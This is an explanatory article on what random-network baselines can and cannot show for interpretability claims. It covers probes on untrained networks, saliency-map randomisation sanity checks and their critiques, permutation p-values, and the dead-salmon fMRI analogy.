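# What a Random-Network Baseline Does and Does Not Rule Out for Interpretability Claims

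## What a random-network baseline is and what question it asks

Interpretability research tries to work out what information the parts of a neural network carry and what those parts contribute to the output. To check a finding against a random-network baseline, researchers run the same interpretability method on a network of the same design whose weights are untrained or scrambled, then compare the two results. The comparison alone doesn't justify dismissing the original findings when the method finds just as much in the random network, or treating them as established when it finds less, though some readers draw these conclusions.

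### Weights, scores and claims

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes h = f(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets (usually counted among the weights) and f is a simple nonlinear function. The numbers in h are the layer's activations, which depend on the input, while the weights stay the same across inputs.

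Software draws a network's starting weights at random, usually from a distribution scaled to the size of the layer so that signals neither shrink toward zero nor grow out of control as they pass through. Training then uses many examples to repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the network's error. Even before the first adjustment, the network computes a function, though not one that anyone chose. The same input always gives the same activations, and different inputs nearly always give different ones.

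A "random network" can have the weights a model had before its first training step (its step-0 weights), new weights drawn from the same distribution, or a shuffled copy of the trained weights. Some researchers leave one part trained, often the embeddings (the table that gives each word its starting list of numbers), and randomise the rest. All of these are null models, or nulls, which are systems deliberately altered to lack the property under test.

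A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher collects sentences, half of them about food, records the activations they produce in the sixth layer of a language model, and fits a probe to tell the food sentences from the others. Fitting the probe is the method. The probe correctly classifies 86% of the sentences held back from the fitting, so its score is 0.86. "The model has learned a concept of food" is a claim, and the score alone doesn't establish it. The researcher could also have made a weaker claim, that a linear formula can predict the topic from layer-six activations, or a stronger one, that the model uses this information when it picks its next word.

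Now suppose a probe on a random network also scores 0.86. The modest claim is still true, and it is true of both networks. The trained network's score is no longer evidence for the claim about learning. There was already no evidence for the claim about use, since nobody has yet interfered with the activations to see what changes.

### Four places a score can come from

Part of the 0.86 comes from the input. Sentences about food contain words like "soup" and "oven", so a classifier given only the words would do well. A random network preserves this information. It turns "soup" into a list of numbers that looks meaningless, but the list is fixed and differs from the list for "engine", which is all a probe needs. Input-driven structure is regularity that was already in the data and that a network carries forward whatever its weights are.

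The architecture also contributes regularity before any training, called architecture-driven structure. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, residual connections add each layer's result to its input, so traces of the original words survive many layers of random arithmetic. Attention, which moves information between words, tends to compute a rough average over the preceding words when its weights are small and random, so the last position ends up with a trace of the whole sentence.

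A probe can also succeed because the method is flexible. A linear probe on 768 activations has 769 adjustable numbers, and given 500 labelled sentences it can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Testing on held-out sentences detects this overfitting, but it doesn't rule out a probe that learns the task on its own, by building a list of food words from the labelled examples, or a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one. Potts (2026) argues in *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on the field's methods, that as activation vectors grow, a powerful enough method is nearly certain to find some direction in them that correlates with almost any target.

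Learned structure is whatever is present because of training and absent from suitable nulls. A random-network baseline keeps the input, architecture and method the same but removes the training. It therefore measures only how much of the score we would have got without training.

In a study that predicts recordings of human brain activity from the activations of language models, Parra (2026, *Language, Not Code Abstraction*) notes that an untrained transformer still comes with a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), information about word order, attention, many random nonlinear features, and a regression fitted to the brain data. Parra therefore treats the random networks as a reference for what training adds and warns that they are "not a chance level".

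The tokenizer in that list is a slight complication because it was itself learned from text. Random-network baselines are often not entirely untrained. If a researcher keeps the trained embeddings, for instance, the baseline also contains learned structure, and the comparison measures only what training did to the later layers. The four sources also interact, since training may amplify something the input already supplied.

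The same concern also arises outside language models. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) examines a particle-physics network and uses two null controls to separate learned physics from "architecture or marginal statistics". The standard quality scores for the paper's analysis tool did not distinguish the trained network from the controls.

### Two inferences that skip a premise

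"It also works on random networks, so the findings are meaningless" is an objection with a good argument behind it. An instrument that gives the same reading whether or not a thing is present is not detecting that thing. A random network has learned nothing, so if a method reports learned concepts there, it is unclear why we should believe it when it reports them elsewhere. After papers reported results of this sort, a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, raised this worry about sparse autoencoders, a tool that rewrites activations as a few active units out of many.

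The argument works only if the random network lacks whatever the finding describes. It does lack things that only training can produce, so in those cases the score doesn't support the claim about learning. But a random network still contains information about its input and effects of its own design, so a method that finds these has found something that is there. Potts grants that such features are "truly represented" in the network, even though they don't seem significant to us.

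A second gap is that equal scores do not mean equal findings. Several replies in the same thread blamed the score. They argued that units that respond to one particular word are the easiest to describe and that random networks have many of them, so a tie on a score for describing units could hide large differences in what the units respond to. A tie also does not show that training added nothing, only that this score did not capture whatever training added.

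Comparing a trained network with random ones works like a controlled experiment. The architecture, inputs and method are the same and only the training differs, so if the trained network scores higher and the gap isn't noise, training caused it. This doesn't show that training caused the gap in the way the claim describes. That conclusion also requires that training could not have raised the score in any other way, and training changes many things at once, including the size of the activations and the number of directions they spread over.

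In Parra's study, five models trained on machine code (written out as text) from different random starts arranged a set of English sentences in very similar ways. Their agreement averaged 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.67 for random networks and 0.90 for models trained on English stories. If agreement between runs were the test for a brain-like representation, the machine-code models would have beaten the random baseline. But on the same sentences, they predicted brain activity no better than random networks did. Their activations had collapsed to about three effective dimensions, which probably makes agreement easier to reach. Training had produced the agreement, but that agreement was not evidence that the representations were brain-like. The title of *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) states the general lesson.

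### The test with B random networks

Random networks differ among themselves, so a comparison with a single one says little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice in the field, sets out a formal test. Choose a score T and compute it on the trained network. Then draw B random networks, run the whole method on each of them (with a fresh probe every time), and collect the B null scores. The p-value is

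p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

This amounts to ranking the trained network's score among those of the B random networks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network's result would be one more draw from the same pool, equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. It would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1) and in the top two with probability 2/(B + 1).

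If B = 20 and the probes on the random networks score between 0.77 and 0.83, the trained network's 0.86 is above all of them, so the count is zero and p = 1/21, about 0.048. This is the smallest p that 20 random networks can give, so even a trained score of 0.99 would get the same value. If one random network had reached 0.86, p would be 2/21, about 0.095, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold. With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, about 0.0099.

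The added ones keep the false-alarm rate from exceeding the chosen threshold. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows what happens without them. If we divide the count by B alone, with B = 20 and a threshold of 0.05, we declare success when at most one null score reaches the observed score. When there is nothing to find, that happens 2 times in 21, a false-alarm rate of 0.095, nearly double the intended rate. Dividing by B alone also produces p-values of exactly zero. In a genetics example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random shuffles for each, about 30 genes would get p = 0 even if none of them had any effect, and no later correction can raise a p-value of zero.

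Interpretability researchers often examine thousands of units at a time, so many units can pass a random-network test by chance. Suppose someone compares each of 6,000 units with 20 random counterparts and keeps every unit that reaches p = 0.048. About 286 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.05/6,000, which takes roughly 120,000 random networks to reach. Testing one summary score for the whole network requires far fewer random networks.

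Studies tend to use too few random networks. Parra had three, and with B = 3 the formula cannot give a p-value below 0.25. Parra also trained five English models, and comparing the two groups allowed a lower p-value. On two of the four benchmarks, every English model beat every random one (p = 0.036 on a rank test). In the main analysis, however, the difference was not significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.145).

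The meaning of a p-value of this kind also depends on the choice of nulls. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) tested whether physical quantities, such as the steepness of a wave, could be read from the activations of networks trained to solve equations from physics. A common null shuffles the values of the quantity across points in space and time. Every quantity passed that test easily, because shuffling destroys smoothness and any network of this type, trained or not, computes smooth functions. The paper therefore switched to null networks, some untrained and some trained on other equations. For one term of the Burgers equation, which describes how shock waves form, a probe on the trained network's last layer scored 0.66, where 1 is perfect, while 95% of the null networks scored below 0.08.

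Each equation in the main set had 20 of these nulls, five untrained and 15 trained on something else. The 15 trained nulls came from five equations with three random starts each, so the 20 are not independent draws from one pool. Using B = 20 in the formula, which gives 1/21, would therefore overstate the precision.

*Interpretability As A Science*, an essay on hypothesis testing for neural networks, illustrates why the comparison group matters with the example of apples, which may have a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but not compared with other fruit.

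### How large the gap is

Rank doesn't measure the size of the gap, so that needs to be reported separately. In the earlier food probe example, half the sentences are about food, so guessing scores 0.50. The random networks average 0.80 and the trained network scores 0.86.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain over chance | 0.86 − 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Random network's gain over chance | 0.80 − 0.50 | 0.30 |
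| Increment over the null | 0.86 − 0.80 | 0.06 |

Compared only with chance, the model appears to have gained 36 points, but 30 of those were available with no training. For a claim about what the model learned, the relevant figure is the remaining 6 points. A result can therefore look impressive against chance even when training added little.

It would be a mistake, though, to read the 0.06 as the amount the network learned. Imagine that the random networks average 0.98 and the trained one scores 0.99. The increment is 0.01, but it could never have been more than 0.02, because accuracy stops at 1. This is a ceiling effect: the task is so easy that both networks are pressed up against the top of the scale, and the score has no room to show a difference. Counted in errors the picture even reverses. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 removes half of the remaining mistakes, while going from 0.80 to 0.86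 removes 30% of them. (With 1,000 test sentences, a gap of 0.01 is also less than two standard errors, so it might be nothing.)

The two networks in the 0.98 and 0.99 case could be doing completely different things. A probe on the random network has to rely on which words are present. If a test sentence is about paella and "paella" never occurred in the labelled examples, the probe has no basis for classifying it, because random weights give "paella" a list of numbers unrelated to the one for "soup". A trained network may well have put the two words close together. On a test set made up entirely of unfamiliar dishes, the random network might fall to 0.55 and the trained one to 0.93, widening the gap from one point to 38. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a similar contrast, using a task that a linear formula cannot solve directly from the input words. A small gap on an easy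 task is therefore weak evidence that the trained network learned little, and quite good evidence that the task was unsuitable for finding out.

### The dead salmon

When a method finds structure in a random network, researchers often call the result a "dead salmon". The name comes from a 2009 conference poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. An fMRI scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel separately for a change in signal while the photographs are on display. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

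At a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight of 8,064 voxels pass by chance, and the smoothing that analysts apply to such images makes these false positives cluster. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxel remained significant, even at a very lax threshold of 0.25.

Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the poster was meant to push the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics into using basic corrections. In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008, 67 of which had not made a correction. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people in the field think about corrections.

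The analogy is exact for some results in AI. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a search through the activations of a randomised BERT, an early language model, for correlations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, the search found nominally significant correlations. According to the paper, these should disappear under a standard correction, as the salmon's significant voxels did.

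The food probe's 0.80 on random networks reflects a real ability to tell food sentences from the rest far better than chance, unlike the salmon result, which was sampling noise. The probe would score about 0.80 again with new sentences and newly drawn weights, and the result would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. More data would only make the estimate more precise. A random network also processes its whole input, whereas the salmon had no brain activity for the scanner to detect.

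So a stricter threshold against chance, which corrects the salmon result, doesn't help here. The probe has to be compared with something other than chance, and random networks provide that comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the comparison but also calls it "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations of the same network can all clear it.

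## Saliency maps that look the same after the weights are randomised

A saliency map is a picture that marks how much each pixel of an image mattered to a network's answer. If a network labels a photograph "junco", a kind of small bird, the map might be bright over the bird and dark over the branch behind it.

By 2018 researchers had many methods for drawing saliency maps but no known correct maps to compare the results with, so they often judged a method by how sensible its maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't need correct maps. The test compares the map for a trained network with the map for the same image after the network's weights are randomised. The score is the similarity between the two maps, so a method passes if the score is low.

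### The 2018 test

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the top layer, which produces the class scores, then each layer below it in turn until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. They repeated the tests on small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and clothing.

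They used four measures of similarity. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which rank each map's pixels by importance and compare the rankings, giving 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They computed one on signed values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against a class, and the other on absolute values, which discard that distinction. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four scores were within 0.005 of zero.

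| Method | How it builds the map | Result of randomising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | How much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value | Outline stayed, signs changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a reference image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Outline stayed, signs changed |
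| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |

Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed nearly the same even after the cascade had randomised the whole network. Adebayo and colleagues also applied the method to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and the maps from the trained and random versions were "virtually indistinguishable".

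"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without any network or training, and found the two strikingly similar. A one-layer network shows how this can happen. The network slides a 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of those of the filter's nine weights that contributed to a positive result. In a flat patch of sky, the results all have the same sign, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the signs change and the gradient changes with them, which draws an outline. This happens with almost any filter weights, so the outline comes from the image and the architecture.

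### What an unchanged map rules out

If a saliency map stays the same when the trained weights are randomised, it doesn't show what the network learned. Suppose a doctor wants to check that the bone-age network relies on the bones and not on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A Guided Backpropagation map that highlights the bones is no evidence of this, because an untrained network would give the same map.

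The map may still accurately describe the image, or the function that the random network computes. That network's output depends on some pixels more than others, and these could be the same pixels the trained network depends on. Adebayo and colleagues allow that this kind of explanation could be informative for tasks where we only need to know about the architecture.

Whether a map counts as unchanged also depends on how we compare the maps, which layers we randomise and what task the network learned. Later papers criticised the test on all three points.

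### How the comparison treats signs, zeros and noise

The first objection came before the full paper. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, which traced the result for Integrated Gradients on MNIST to how the workshop paper compared the maps.

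Integrated Gradients gives pixel i the value (x_i − x′_i) × (average gradient), where x is the image and x′ is the reference image, here all black. A black pixel in the image therefore gets exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation between maps. If two maps are both zero at a fraction p of pixels and have unrelated positive values elsewhere, their rank correlation is about 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²), which is 0.86 when p is 0.5 and 0.98 when p is 0.8. The near-perfect correlation in the workshop paper was therefore close to what two unrelated networks would give.

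When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It stayed above zero because both maps still contained the factor x_i − x′_i, and multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers gives a correlation of about 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. They added that this doesn't make the maps trustworthy. The full paper later that year reported signed and unsigned results side by side, which is why the table shows a mixed result for Integrated Gradients.

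In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of that factor by computing Integrated Gradients with and without it. On Inception, SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. Rank correlation fell close to zero for both versions after the first step of randomisation, so both pass the check by that measure.

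Noise creates the opposite problem, because it makes a method look better than it is. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one factor in the SSIM formula:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If either map is pure noise, the covariance averages zero and the factor is small. A method that output new random numbers each time, without using the network, would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so the plain gradient's good result in 2018 may partly reflect how noisy its maps are.

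Cosine similarity, another common choice, can stay high even when a map changes completely. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was negative, and their top tenth of regions overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map had failed the test. Smooth maps with no negative values can score this high even if they are unrelated. If the values in each map have a standard deviation of a fifth of their mean, the cosine is about 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96.

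Researchers still disagree about which measure to use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of the classifier VGG16, and SSIM was the only measure that showed a change in the maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports rank correlation and edge directions instead. This doesn't solve the noise problem, because noise also lowers rank correlation.

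### Which layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same during a top-down cascade. The partly randomised network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, still trained, and g is the upper part, now random. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g receives no information about it, whatever g's weights are. A faithful map must therefore leave that pixel dark both before and after g is randomised.

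They tested this on VGG-16, keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which shares out the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Faces, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed prominent in the maps, while a lake surface and grass stayed unimportant.

Strong signals also tend to survive random weights. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Residual connections preserve even more of the signal because they bypass the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has residual connections, the scores for its 1,000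 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The saliency map barely changed, which correctly reflected how little the network had changed.

This is a good reason to distrust results from the middle of a cascade. It is a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, because that method's maps in the 2018 study were still unchanged at the end of the cascade, when no trained φ remained to explain the similarity.

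The order in which layers are randomised also affects the result. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) ran the cascade from the top down and from the bottom up on two ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy dropped to chance after the first randomised layer in both directions, but SSIM tended to fall faster from the bottom up. Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down, appeared to respond to the weights when the cascade ran from the bottom up. Randomising the lowest layer affects every layer above it, whereas randomising the top layer affects only the last step. Some researchers now report results for several orders. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), for example, reports low correlations after the first randomised layer in top-down, bottom-up and single-layer tests.

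### The task the network learned

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A random network responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, while a trained network does so because its task is to classify digits. A good saliency method could therefore give similar maps for both.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network is like and which images the researchers test it on, so it can hide the effect of the weights on the map. They propose averaging the difference over several tasks:

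Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

S is the map for image x, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The 2018 test used only ordinary tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld argue that there is no reason to limit the test to these.

So they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the input than a random one. In one, they divided ImageNet classes into two groups and paired pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the item from the first group, here the espresso. The Guided Backpropagation map for a network trained to about 77% accuracy highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both pictures. An edge detector would have highlighted both, so Guided Backpropagation can't be just an edge detector.

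This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to trained weights, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs or X-rays, where people would want to use it. Yona and Greenfeld also judged example maps by eye, but they knew the right map because they had designed the task. The plain gradient passed too, so they suspected that the test, when done carefully, is too weak to separate the methods.

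The same saliency formula can also fail on photographs and pass on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the cascade on BERT with sentences labelled by sentiment, and Integrated Gradients passed with or without the input factor. They summed the importance scores across each word's embedding to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled in the sum, so the factor had little effect.

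One way to check for input-driven structure is to compare the map with the input directly. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares maps from a trained weather model with the input data and with maps from five randomised copies of the network. For each prediction, it shows the randomised copy's map that is most similar to the trained network's, which makes the test harder to pass.

### Changed maps are not necessarily faithful

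A map is faithful if it highlights the parts of the image that affect the output. Occlusion tests check this by covering the regions that a map ranks highest and recording how far the class score falls. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 top-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation had ranked below all three in the randomisation test.

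Occlusion alone can't settle the matter, because its ranking of methods depends on what replaces the covered pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images and found that their order changed with the replacement. It proves that this happens even for a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting pixel i to zero removes w_i x_i from the output. This is the pixel's gradient × input score, so gradient × input ranks the pixels perfectly. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the output in proportion to w_i, which favours the plain gradient. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists other choices that matter, including the size of the covered regions.

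Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the randomisation test instead. Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34. Their Efficient version compares only the trained network with a fully random one, so the order of layers no longer matters, and it replaces similarity with a change in complexity:

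(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of a map's values sorted into 100 bins. Entropy is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The assumption is that a faithful map should become more disordered when the network does. On this score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image), reversing the 2018 order.

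In a reliability benchmark with 16 combinations of data, network and methods, at least one repaired version beat the original test every time, though often by less than the variation between runs. However, in a few settings the Efficient version ranked a map of pure noise above real methods, including GradCAM. The entropy also does not depend on where the values are, so a map that moved from the bird to the branch but kept the same mix of values would score zero, as if nothing had changed.

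The saliency maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomised, so in their view every method passes if the test is treated as pass-or-fail. Binder and colleagues also accept using the test this way, and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass.

The test is still used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes it among the metrics for evaluating explanations, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the Efficient version to satellite and aerial images. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) runs the original cascade alongside occlusion tests and tests of whether the map finds the labelled object, because a method could do well on both while hardly depending on the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing necessary but not sufficient for a method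 to count as an explanation. For example, a program that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass the test, because its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but the maps would not explain anything.

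## Probes that read information from untrained networks

A probe can score well on an untrained network because random weights preserve most of the information about which words the input contains. Similarly, a saliency map can look convincing because it copies edges from the image.

### Why random weights preserve the input

If a language model's vocabulary has V tokens (words or pieces of words), we can write each token as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. A layer with d units has a d × V weight matrix W, which is random in an untrained network. If we leave out the offsets and the nonlinear function for now, the layer turns token v into w_v, the column of W for that token.

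If V is at most d and the weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, the columns are linearly independent with probability 1, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. When the columns are drawn one at a time, the first k span a k-dimensional subspace. If k is less than d, this subspace has zero volume in the full space, just as a plane has zero volume in a room, so the next column has zero probability of landing in it.

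Now give every token a label y_v, for example 1 for food words and 0 for all others. A linear probe needs a list of weights a such that a · w_v = y_v for every token, which makes V equations in d unknowns. Because the columns are independent, there is always a solution:

a = W(WᵀW)⁻¹y

Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives Wᵀa = y, the equations we wanted to solve. So a linear probe can pick out food words perfectly from random activations, and it could do the same for words whose third letter is "r" or words chosen by coin toss. Nothing about food went into W, so the probe's success is no evidence that the network represents food.

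The formula uses the label of every token, whereas a real probe has to learn the labels from examples. For a token that never occurs in the examples, like "paella" in the earlier case, the probe's output is noise.

### More tokens than dimensions

BERT has about 30,000 tokens and 768 activations per layer, so V is much larger than d and the equations usually have no exact solution. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear boundary through the origin can split N points in general position into two groups in every possible way when N is at most d, in half of the possible ways when N is 2d, and in almost none of them when N is far above 2d. A linear probe therefore can't decode an arbitrary label for all 30,000 tokens.

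A linear probe can still decode many labels approximately, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If we scale each word's column to length 1, the dot product of two different columns averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.036 for BERT. A crude probe that sums the columns of k food words outputs about 1 for each of those words and about 0 for any other word, plus noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). With 30 food words, the noise is 0.20, and a cutoff of 0.5 misclassifies about 0.6% of the other words as food. With 300 food words, the noise is 0.63 and the error rises to about 21%.

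Averaging the activations over a sentence adds more noise. In a sentence of n words, a single food word still contributes 1 to the summed output, but the noise grows to √(nk/d). Dividing by n to get the average shrinks both equally. For 20 words and a list of 30 food words, the noise is 0.88, and the crude probe would wrongly accept about 29% of sentences that contain no food word. A fitted probe can do better by adjusting its weights to the words that occur most often. Averaging also loses word order. If each word's vector is fixed, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

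Even so, much of the information survives, because a sentence uses only a few of the 30,000 tokens. In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues used compressed sensing, the theory of recovering mostly-zero signals from a small number of measurements, to show that combined word vectors preserve essentially all the information in a text's counts of words and short phrases. They also showed that compressed vectors of this kind are about as good as the original counts for linear classification of documents. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (2019) analyses this comparison for random word vectors. A classifier doesn't need to recover the full list of words. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) points out that recovering the list is strictly harder than preserving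 the similarities between texts.

### Early results with untrained sentence encoders

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. Each task had 100,000 training sentences. The untrained encoders had random weights but took pretrained word embeddings as input, so this baseline already contained learned information about words.

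One of these encoders was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. A probe on the untrained LSTM identified the tense of the main verb with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.5% after the LSTM had learned to translate English into French. Training the encoder raised the probe's accuracy at identifying the arrangement of a sentence's main phrases from 71.8% to 81.9%, but lowered its accuracy at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained from 88.8% to 58.3%. Translation doesn't require the encoder to keep every word easy for a probe to identify, so probe accuracy can fall below the untrained baseline even when training has succeeded.

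In another task, the probe had to tell whether someone had replaced a noun or verb in the sentence with an odd one. The untrained LSTM scored 73.3%, while averaging the word embeddings gave only 54.2%. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the architecture itself must help. But Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, got 49.7%, which is chance, from a random LSTM of the same general type. The two studies used different embeddings and network sizes. Wieting and Kiela also warn that the handling of padding, the blank symbols that bring sentences to equal length, can inadvertently favour some methods. It is unclear why the results differ, so the 73.3% is weak evidence that the architecture itself produces structure.

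In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used a stricter baseline in which the word embeddings were random too. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and its "supertag", one of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied the number of labelled sentences used to train the probes. The table compares the best layer of the random LSTMs, the best layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences, and a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

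| Task and share of probe data | Random LSTM | Trained LSTM | Gap | Most frequent tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 100% | 93.8 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 | 81.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 | 71.6 |
| Supertag, 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 | 62.3 |

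Training the network seems to add only 3 points to a part-of-speech probe's score when the probe is trained on all the data, about 50,000 sentences, but 20 points when the probe is trained on 1% of it. The networks are the same in both cases, so neither figure can be the amount the network learned.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on random networks were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. They tested this by training probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activations. These probes did better on the random LSTMs than on any trained one. The random LSTMs preserved more of the input, but the trained networks had organised it in a way that let a probe generalise from a few examples.

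The amount of data used to train the probe can change which network scores higher. An LSTM trained on 63 million sentences to reproduce its input scored 2 points below the random network on part-of-speech tagging when the probe was trained on all the data, and almost 6 points above it when the probe was trained on 1%.

The study also tests the projection argument directly. The random embeddings had only 500 dimensions for a vocabulary of 50,000, but probes on them scored 90.2% on part-of-speech tagging, about the same as the most-frequent-tag rule. The probes therefore recovered nearly everything that word identity alone could provide. However, they were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes.

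Wieting and Kiela compared trained sentence encoders with random ones on ten standard tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. All the random encoders used pretrained word embeddings. InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, scored 1.7 points higher on average than the best random encoder. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder, though SkipThought used older word embeddings.

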